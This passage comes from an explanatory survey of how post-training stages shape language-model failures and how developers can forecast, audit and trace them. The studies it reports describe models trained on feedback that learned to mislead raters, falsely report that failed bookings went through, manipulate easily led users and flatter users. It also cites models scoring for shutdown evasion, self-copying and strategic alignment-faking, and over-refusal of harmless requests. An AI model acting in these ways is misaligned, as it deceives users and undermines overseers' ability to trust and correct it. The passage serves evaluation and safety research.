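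The objections to the programming result are weaker. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

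Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real raters with limited time can't check a long article either. They still called the deception unintended because they had not prompted or trained the models to deceive, though they granted that intention is a matter of degree. They also pointed out that popular reinforcement learning software often truncates long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts.

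The reply justifies withholding the story from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the policy. Raters are often short of time, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it has no way to answer. The original paper doesn't mention withholding the story from either model. Earlier studies had also withheld the story from judges, but they gave the judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

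The experiment still shows that people with the passage in front of them can be misled by arguments optimised against a reward that can't check the facts. But its figures of 24 and 18 points are poor estimates of the effect when the reward model and the policy have the information they need.

### A judge with the whole problem

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge received the full problem and solution, so the objection about missing information does not apply. It decided whether the final answer was correct, and its verdict was the reward. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

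Reward kept rising during training, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. A judge with all the relevant information can therefore still lose its ability to catch errors if it is too weak to use that information well.

The researchers then added a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers, and it held up better as training continued. The critic needed a limit of 150 words or fewer because it otherwise won almost every exchange by writing at length. No people took part, so the experiment supports the mechanism but can't show how quickly human raters would be misled.

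### Training on user feedback

Users often rate advice before they know how it will turn out. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping assistant has a table of product features that the customer can't see. If it wrongly says a television has 8K resolution, the customer leaves happy and discovers the mistake at home. Training on ratings given at the end of the conversation rewards the false claim.

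The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B with DPO on such immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met their needs. A larger Llama model played the customer during training, and then 200 people tried the assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
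| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users would have rated the two assistants equally good in a satisfaction survey at the end of the conversation. This comparison is the best recent evidence from real people, but it includes only two trained models, not the model they started from.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing comparison, using a language model instead of people to classify the assistant's claims. When the table showed that a product lacked the requested feature, the assistant claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the table left the feature blank, the figures were 20.9% and 84.5%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell which products had the feature,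 so RLHF seems to have affected its claims to customers more than this ability.

A failure can also be confined to the users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-tuned Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users whose profiles suggested that they were easily led, while giving other users suitable advice. It did this even when the easily led users made up only 2% of the total. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration. Filtering the training conversations with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler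 manipulation in others.

Evidence from real users' ratings is milder. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared a standard Llama 3.1 8B chat model with versions trained on preferences that they and others had given two years earlier. Participants preferred the trained versions, which wrote longer answers and scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. The study did not measure factual errors.

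### Persuasion at each stage

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of SFT and a preference-based method separately in models trained to persuade. British adults discussed political issues with Llama 3.1 models of two sizes. SFT on about 9,000 persuasive conversations had no significant effect on how far people's opinions moved, and it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. Best-of-N sampling, with a reward model trained to predict changes of opinion, moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

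*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with 835 participants and one 8-billion-parameter model. SFT on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with an earlier version of the model fine-tuned on conspiracy websites. A variant of DPO then added only 0.03. Its preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the SFT data, so they may have contained little that the model hadn't already learned. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on more than 56,000 new conversations.

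Both experiments measured shifts in political opinion, not approval of wrong answers. The loss of accuracy in the British study is still relevant, because nothing in the reward favoured false claims. The models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive, and they also tended to get more of those claims wrong. Instructing a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims.

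## Predicting later failures from the supervised checkpoint

Most of what determines the result of preference optimisation is available before the run starts. The reweighting formula depends on the SFT model and the reward model, and in DPO the preference pairs take the reward model's place. Several checks use these inputs to estimate which faults will grow. They take far less compute than a training run, and they predict the direction of a change better than its size.

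### Best-of-N as a preview

Best-of-N sampling imitates preference optimisation without changing the model. The developer needs the SFT checkpoint, the reward model, prompts on which the fault could appear and a reliable way to recognise it. For each prompt, the SFT model writes $n$ answers, say 64. The developer scores them all, marks the flawed ones and works out how often the top-scoring answer out of $N$ would be flawed, for $N$ from 1 upwards. This takes no further sampling. With the answers in order from the lowest score to the highest, the one in position $i$ has the top score in a random group of $N$ with probability

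$$\binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

and the sum of these probabilities over the flawed answers is the fault rate at $N$.

If 2% of answers contain a flaw and those answers always score highest, the flaw's rate rises to about 8% at $N = 4$, 28% at $N = 16$ and 73% at $N = 64$. If the flaw doesn't affect the reward model's scores, the rate stays at 2%. Developers should plot this curve separately for different groups of prompts, because an average can hide a rise on some prompts and a fall on others.

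Shapira and colleagues found such a split when they tested sycophancy. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first one. Because an ordinary sample might contain too few sycophantic answers to measure, they had a model write 64 answers to each prompt under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

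On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-$N$ to a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average and fell on those where corrective answers did.

An answer written to support the user may also sound warmer or less hedged, so part of the measured gap could be a preference for tone. The evidence about actual training is also weaker. A PPO version of the same Llama model was more sycophantic than the SFT version, but this is one comparison between public checkpoints. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that selection and training change answers in the same direction. Liu, Miao and colleagues edited a reward model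 to depend less on attributes such as length and agreement. With the edited reward, both best-of-N selection and GRPO training gave less verbose and less sycophantic answers of about the same quality, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5.

The scores from a preview also determine how large a correction the reward needs. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that keeps a fault from growing on a prompt is $\lambda \log(m_1/m_0)$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over flawed and sound answers. If every flawed answer scores 2 points too high, the penalty is 2 points. They did not test this penalty in a training run.

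A best-of-N preview stays close to the SFT model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 for $N = 16$. To match an RLHF run that ends at a KL of 20, $N$ would have to be over a billion. Best-of-N also uses only which answer scores highest, while RLHF responds to the margin as well. The slope of the curve therefore predicts later failures better than its height does.

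### Auditing the reward model

If the SFT model rarely shows a fault, a preview has almost nothing to select. A reward-model audit avoids this problem by writing the fault into existing answers. The auditor changes one attribute of an answer, such as its length, stated confidence or agreement with the user, and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. Leng and colleagues ran this kind of audit when they added confidence lines to answers and found that higher confidence numbers received higher scores.

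Changing only one attribute of an answer is hard, because a language model that lengthens an answer will also rephrase it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) address this by rewriting each answer to add the attribute, then rewriting the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so any polish that rewriting adds is present in both. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness on 100 questions each, using four reward models and three commercial models as judges. Three people also chose between the two versions for every question.

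The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five attributes, their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models' choices conflicted most often for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%, and least often for lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, while the commercial judges chose them 75–85% of the time.

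Conflict with human judgement shows where a reward model has made a mistake, but a fault can grow even where the two agree. If people like lists and the reward model scores them higher, RLHF will still produce more lists, perhaps more than anyone wants. To forecast how much an attribute will grow, the auditor needs to know whether the reward model scores it higher and by how many points. With λ at 0.1, even an average gap of 0.5 points multiplies the odds of the attribute by about 150.

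An auditor can also start from pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. *DynaCF* (2026) keeps the prompt and the rejected answer fixed and strips formatting, verbosity or tone from the preferred answer while preserving its content. If the stripped version scores below the rejected answer, the original ranking was correct but depended on those superficial features.

Auditing one reward model reveals little about how another will behave. In the *BiasReducer* experiments, the five reward models agreed with users between 20% and 51% of the time on Chatbot Arena comparisons where style conflicted with the users' choice.

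Attributes also interact. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier work found that training a policy to exploit either length bias or sycophancy also increased the other. The same paper finds that answers that endorse the user's action are about 125 characters shorter than those that don't, though a different measure of sycophancy showed no reliable link with length. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement by accident. After correcting one bias, developers should repeat the audit for the others.

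### Auditing the preference data

DPO has no separate reward model to audit, so the developer has to examine the preference pairs. Simply reading them works poorly. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither frontier models nor human annotators can reliably spot the signals in training data that lead to unintended behaviour.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, found that failures are hard to predict from SFT data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and asked forecasters whether each of 16 failures, including sycophancy and deception, would increase. Frontier models that read 100 examples from a dataset achieved AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.65. A model asked to forecast its own behaviour did worse than chance.

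A system that combined four measurements reached 0.80. For two of them, an AI auditor searched the whole dataset and rated how coherently the data pushed towards the failure and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour in general. The other two were how often that failure had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model already showed it. Half of the datasets were synthetic, and multiple-choice questions stood in for real behaviour. Chen and colleagues did not test preference optimisation, where the signal lies in the difference between two answers and may be harder to detect.

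The simplest useful audit of preference data looks at which models wrote the answers, not at the text. The developer tests each model for the fault, then averages the rates separately for the preferred and rejected answers, weighting each model by the number of answers it wrote. Suppose 60% of the preferred answers come from a model that abandons correct answers 15% of the time and 40% from one that does so 5% of the time. The preferred side then averages 11%. If the rejected side averages 2%, the log-ratio is $\ln(11/2)$, about 1.7, a sign that the pairs may push the model toward the fault. A value near zero suggests that they will not push it much either way.

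This measure predicted sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiments, where neither reading nor filtering individual pairs found the cause. It requires a record of which model wrote which answer, so Blank and colleagues could not calculate it for Tülu 3, whose dataset doesn't include one. A developer also can't tell from a high ratio which pairs to remove. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that changes to the data or the loss alone failed to control this sycophancy. They reduced it by penalising the model during DPO for basing its preferences on an internal signal of sycophancy.

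To compare writers, the developer must name a fault in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search for faults nobody has named. They run each pair of preferred and rejected answers through a language model and use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features, to find concepts more active in the preferred answers. They tried this on Dolci, the preference data of Olmo 3, and then trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on that data to check the predictions.

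Across the whole dataset, the predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in how features changed after DPO. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained only 58%, partly because many of those kinds each make up about 0.1% of the data. The audit had suggested that Dolci would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model scored lower for safety than the SFT checkpoint. It also accepted the premises of speculative physics questions more readily.

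Those percentages describe features on prompts from the training data, so they don't show that an auditor could predict a sycophancy rate on new questions. Choosing which of the many flagged concepts to worry about still takes human judgement.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Some faults are too rare at the SFT checkpoint for a tester to see even one example. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how often such a fault will appear when many more people use the same model. They measure the probability $p$ that a prompt would produce the fault, rather than just whether it did, by sampling many answers or, for a specific piece of text, by computing the probability the model assigns to it.

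Most of the risk comes from a few unusually dangerous prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line,

$$-\log n = a\,\psi_n + b$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extending the line gives the riskiest prompt to expect in a much larger set.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces the fault once in a million answers ($10^{-6}$), and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should produce the fault about once in 460 answers, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

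Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some missed badly. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

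Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and tested forecasts of how many prompts would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. The forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method. The actions were options in multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to open-ended use.

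These forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the test prompts and that the model stays the same. Preference optimisation violates the second assumption. A developer could combine the forecast with a reward-model audit to get a rough scenario. For example, if the developer estimates from the audit that training will multiply the odds of the fault by 55, a prompt that produces the fault once in 60 answers would produce it almost half the time after training. Jones and colleagues did not test this combination, and it is subject to the errors of both methods.

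Measuring probabilities is also useful without any extrapolation. In 10,000 SFT answers, the recipe assistant may never claim to have cooked a dish for friends. A developer can still measure the probability of a sentence making that claim and check whether the reward model scores it highly, but must first think of the sentence, which is difficult.

### When a better SFT score leads to a worse model

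Developers often test SFT checkpoints and keep the one that scores best. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, show that this can select the wrong one. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, first with SFT and then with RLVR, using more than a million GPU hours.

Eight passes over the same SFT data gave higher accuracy after SFT than two passes, but lower accuracy after RLVR. Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT accuracy quickly and left less room for later improvement. In one fit across Llama 3 8B checkpoints, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RLVR.

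Two other measurements of the SFT checkpoint predicted the outcome better. One is the loss on held-out examples, which rises when the model has begun to memorise its training data, even while its test accuracy is still improving. The other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is right. If a model answers a problem $n$ times and gets it right $c$ times, the estimate for $k$ attempts is

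$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. Imagine one model that always solves the same 30% of problems and another that solves every problem 30% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 30%, but their Pass@64 scores are 30% and nearly 100%. GRPO can learn from a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds, so the second model has much more to gain.

To compare the predictors, Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the checkpoints and used it to predict the final accuracy of the rest. The table gives the share of variation that each predictor explained, averaged over 100 random splits.

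| What differed between SFT runs | Model | SFT accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss has no entry in the last two rows because losses on different datasets are not comparable. The rank correlation with final accuracy was 0.69 to 0.78 for SFT accuracy and at least 0.90 for the other two predictors. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any checkpoint with both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss, then ranking the rest by Pass@64. To predict an actual score, a developer still has to run reinforcement learning on a few checkpoints and fit a line to the results.

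All of this concerns RLVR on mathematics, where the aim is a higher score. Kang and colleagues did not study DPO or learned rewards, or measure faults such as sycophancy. The reasoning behind Pass@64 should still apply to faults, because how much a fault grows depends partly on how it is spread over prompts, and repeated sampling shows that spread. With 64 answers per prompt, a fault that appears in 2% of answers will turn up on 73% of prompts if it is equally likely on all of them, but on at most 10% if it is confined to a tenth of them. Testers should record the share of prompts with at least one faulty answer as well as the average rate.

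### Which failures still need the trained model

Developers can foresee length inflation and overstated confidence most easily because both are visible in the text and easy to add to an answer for an audit. An audit still misses length growth caused by the training algorithm, such as by GRPO's weaker per-token penalty on long wrong answers. The right check for sycophancy is a best-of-N preview if the next stage is RLHF, or a comparison of the models that wrote the answers if it is DPO, though neither check reliably estimates the final rate of sycophancy.

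Predicting wrong answers that convince people takes more work. The developer would apply best-of-N to questions with known answers, then ask people with limited time to judge the wrong answers that the reward model selects. If they approve a larger share of these answers at $N = 16$ than at $N = 1$, the reward favours persuasive errors.

Testers can detect overconfidence in token probabilities only by examining the model after RLHF, because selecting among the SFT model's answers leaves its probabilities unchanged. They also need the later model to detect faults that spread from one kind of prompt to another through shared parameters, or that develop over several rounds of training. Bhalla and colleagues argue that preference optimisation can hardly teach a behaviour that is too rare after SFT without damaging the model more broadly. If they are right, entirely new failures should be uncommon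 after a single round, but a behaviour can be common enough for training to reinforce and still too rare for a tester to notice.

Training can even move a model against the preferences in the data. For example, DPO on pairs that favoured refusals made two chat models refuse less often. The model therefore still needs testing after training even if the preview shows a flat curve, but a preview that shows a fault growing is a good reason to change the reward or the data before training.

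## Comparing checkpoints to find the stage responsible

A developer who finds a fault in a released model can look for its origin by giving the pretrained, SFT, preference-optimised and final checkpoints the same prompts, with the same settings and judge, and recording the result for each prompt. If the fault is rare in one checkpoint and common in the next, the increase happened during the training between them. The comparison doesn't show why, because a new stage usually changes the data, objective and training settings at once.

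### One model at sixteen checkpoints

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources or self-preservation. They tested the model after SFT, after DPO, at 13 points during RLVR and on release. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks covering shutdown evasion, hacking, self-copying, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing aligned. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and must explain what it would do, including steps people might not notice.

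GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. A high score means that instrumental reasoning appeared in the text, but it doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal. The last two columns of the table count the tasks on which the result differs from the SFT model's.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | Changed towards the behaviour | Changed away from it |
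| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 25.0% (19 of 76) | – | – |
| DPO | 38.2% (29) | 18 | 8 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% (35) | 22 | 6 |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% (17) | 10 | 12 |
| Released | 11.8% (9) | 3 | 13 |

Comparing only the SFT and released models would show that the rate halved but would miss the higher rates in between. Tülu 3's accidental habits also grew at some stages and shrank at others.

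Alparslan and colleagues describe the rate as rising during DPO and early RLVR and peaking at step 200. The peak is doubtful, because the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. The average over the six checkpoints from step 50 to step 200 was 38.6%, almost the same as the rate after DPO. A better description is that the rate rose during DPO, stayed level in early RLVR and fell later.

### Paired statistics on 76 items

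Between SFT and DPO, 50 of the 76 results stayed the same, so they say nothing about the direction of change. Of the 26 that changed, 18 moved towards the behaviour. If DPO had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=18}^{26}\binom{26}{k}\Big/\,2^{26} \approx 0.076$$

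This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Fair coin flips would produce such a split about once in 13 tries, so a rise of 13 percentage points is weak evidence with this many items.

The same test gives these results for other comparisons:

- From SFT to the released model, 13 items changed away from the behaviour and 3 towards it, so p is 0.02. The two checkpoints' 95% confidence intervals overlap, but they ignore the pairing of items and so are a poor guide here.
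- From SFT to step 200, p is 0.004. But Alparslan and colleagues compared 15 checkpoints with SFT, and this one had the largest rise. Multiplying by 15 to allow for that choice gives 0.06.
- From DPO to the released model, the count fell from 29 to 9. The published table compares checkpoints only with SFT, but the least favourable case is that none of the 9 were among the 29. Even then p would be 0.002.
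- In the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% on release. Seventeen items changed away and 7 towards, so p is 0.06.

The fall during RLVR therefore has better statistical support than the rise during DPO.

A developer can work out in advance how many items a comparison needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for yes-or-no results, amounts to

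$$N = 7.85\,\frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of items whose result changes and $\delta$ is the difference between the two rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With the figures for SFT and DPO, $d = 0.34$ and $\delta = 0.13$, the answer is about 147 items, nearly twice as many as InstrumentalEval has. With 76 items and the same $d$, the smallest difference that the test would detect this reliably is about 18 points.

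The formula assumes independent items, but InstrumentalEval's tasks fall into six groups of related scenarios. Kotawala shows the effect of such grouping on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in its top ten, the test was too small to separate the two models reliably. After allowing for similarities between questions in the same subject, that number rose to six.

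Adding test items can't remove the randomness of training, because a public checkpoint comes from a single run. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports two DPO runs on a Llama model with nominally different orderings of the same kind of data. One refused 29.5% of harmless requests and the other 74.8%. With only one run per ordering, nobody can tell whether the ordering or chance caused the difference.

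### Separating the data from the objective

Even a large, repeatable difference between an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because the two stages usually train on different prompts and answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) show how misleading such a comparison can be. They asked models 550 questions on contested topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT changed the answers quickly, in a direction that depended on the dataset. With one dataset, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Preference optimisation on two popular datasets then usually changed the answers much less, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points.

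In those checkpoints, preference optimisation rarely changed a model's values, largely because both answers in most of the preference pairs took a similar stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs for 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer, and trained the same SFT model on them with three methods. When the supportive answers were preferred, support on immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, by 15 under SimPO (a relative of DPO that uses no reference model) and not at all under PPO, so the method matters too.

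Developers can separate these causes with several controls, the simplest of which is to leave out the later stages. Google DeepMind ran only SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models. Rates of misaligned decisions, unsafe answers and cheating on a coding task were similar. SFT therefore seems enough to produce most of these behaviours in Gemini, and the researchers limit their claim to that family. The comparison can't rule out changes in later stages that cancelled each other out, as a rise and a fall partly did in Olmo 3.

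A second control is to run SFT on only the preferred answers from the preference data. If this reproduces the whole change, the model didn't need the rejected answers to learn it. With this control, Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise in Olmo 3's sycophancy to the contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

The third control, identical data under different objectives, is hard to achieve because DPO also needs rejected answers. In their calibration study, Xie and colleagues used random wrong labels as the rejected answers for classification tasks, and empty strings for mathematics and trivia. Plausible wrong answers might have led to different DPO results. Training settings also matter. PPO barely changed the models in Bhatia and colleagues' main experiment, but it changed them more when the KL penalty was smaller.

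All the runs must also start from the same checkpoint. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a Qwen chat model trained with an additional round of SFT and then DPO won 82.0% of decided comparisons with the original chat model. The win rate was only 46.9% when DPO started from the original chat model, and 79.0% with the additional SFT alone, so DPO accounted for little of the 82.0%.

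### Changing the order of the stages

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, kept the questions and answers fixed and varied the sequence of stages. They chose survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. In each training set, a chosen percentage of examples favoured one group's answer. SFT trained the model to produce the favoured answer, DPO trained it to prefer that answer to the other group's, and GRPO rewarded it for choosing that answer.

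Liu and colleagues trained three pretrained models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along five paths. The last stage of each path used the chosen mixture of examples, and any earlier stages used an even one. They then measured how far each model exaggerated the imbalance in the mixture. If 70% of the examples favour Democrats and the model's answers favour them on 85% of the questions, the amplification is 15 percentage points. The table shows the results averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups.

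| Training path | Amplification on questions covered in training | On other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, DPO followed by GRPO amplified the imbalance much less than GRPO followed by DPO in eight of the nine combinations of model and groups. But only the last stage used the uneven data, so reversing the order also changed which method received it. A cleaner comparison is between runs that end in GRPO, with and without an earlier round of DPO on even data. The earlier DPO round cut amplification from about 12 points to about 4 in Llama and OLMo 2, but in Qwen amplification rose from 2 points to 6.

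Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO concentrates a model's probability on so few answers that its samples rarely differ, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. That explanation fits Llama and OLMo 2 but not Qwen. The difference in Qwen may be chance, because when the researchers repeated the Democrat–Republican runs with three random seeds, amplification typically varied by 1 to 9 points, depending on the model and path. The gap between 15.4 and 16.5 in the table is also too small to interpret.

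The order of stages also affected how easily later training could remove a preference. Liu and colleagues started from 11 SFT versions of each model, with leanings from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic. A second round of SFT on a nearly even mixture brought every version back to balance. DPO followed by GRPO had the least amplification but was among the hardest paths to correct. No mixture in the last stage could restore balance for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo 2 versions.

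Two models with the same final political leaning can also differ in how easily that leaning is reversed. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that leaned Democratic after two training stages and weakened the parameter changes made in the second stage. In models that had leaned Republican after the first stage, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped, compared with 1% in models that had leaned Democratic throughout. Comparing only the final scores would not have revealed this difference.

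### False differences from the test itself

A checkpoint's score can change because of the prompt format, even if the behaviour of interest hasn't. The pretrained models Liu and colleagues tested chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so their answers didn't measure their opinions. Bhatia and colleagues got usable answers from pretrained models by adding the word "Response:" to the prompt. This is a reasonable fix, but it means the pretrained and SFT models received slightly different prompts.

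Late in pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues added data containing the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, and the model began to write those tokens in its answers. Its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer read the answers. When they used ordinary text instead of the special tokens, the score was 46.0.

Changing the answer format can also affect models from some stages more than others. Liu and colleagues trained their models to answer with option numbers, then tested them with letters. The training mixture still had nearly its full effect on the SFT models' answers, but much less effect on models that had also gone through DPO or GRPO. A tester who used letters might conclude that the later stages had weakened the preference. When Liu and colleagues kept the numbers but reversed the order of the options, the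 mixture's effect usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned to favour certain numbers as well as certain opinions, so the amplification figures may partly measure the preference for numbers. Testers should shuffle the options and repeat the comparison in a second format.

Decoding settings can also create false differences. Alparslan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If two openings are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the parameters can change the whole response and flip the item's result. Bhatia and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and averaged the scores, which makes such flips less likely. With averaged scores, a paired t-test or a bootstrap over items replaces McNemar's test.

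Alparslan and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If later checkpoints reason for longer before settling on a plan, the limit will cut off more of their plans, and the measured rate can fall even if the model would eventually propose the same plans.

The judge's errors may also differ between checkpoints. Suppose 20% of responses truly show a behaviour at both checkpoints and the judge catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of the other responses after SFT but 15% after DPO, the measured rate rises from 22% to 30%. This could happen if the DPO model discusses risks at greater length.

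Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses to check GPT-4o's scores. The two judges agreed on 55% of items at step 200 and 88% at release, and the paper treats the higher agreement as support for the low final rate. But at most checkpoints, including the first and the last, the agreement rate exactly equals the share of responses that GPT-4o marked as not instrumental. This would happen if Gemini marked almost no responses as instrumental at any checkpoint. Agreement would then rise whenever GPT-4o flagged fewer responses, so it doesn't independently confirm that the rate rose or fell. A better check would be to have people label a sample of responses from each checkpoint, without knowing which checkpoint produced each response, and then compare the judge's error rates across checkpoints.

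## Testing the model that will be deployed

A developer should run the final tests on the exact system that users will get. That includes the parameters after the last training step, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the sampling temperature, any memory of earlier conversations and any tools. Changing any one of these can change a failure rate. After SFT, for example, the same 7-billion-parameter Jais 3 model looped more than twice as often at a temperature of 0.1 as at 0.6.

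Tests of earlier checkpoints can find problems, but they can't replace tests of the released model. If 14% of SFT answers end in a loop, the developer knows there is a problem to fix and has a good idea of where to look. If almost none of the answers flatter the user, the developer still knows little about how often the released model will do so, because preference optimisation can make a rare behaviour common. Failures found early may also disappear, since RLHF fixes some failures on unusual requests.

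The same model name can refer to different systems. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, each with new post-training, and kept the name. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends version-locked evaluation, which ties each result to one fixed version of a model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

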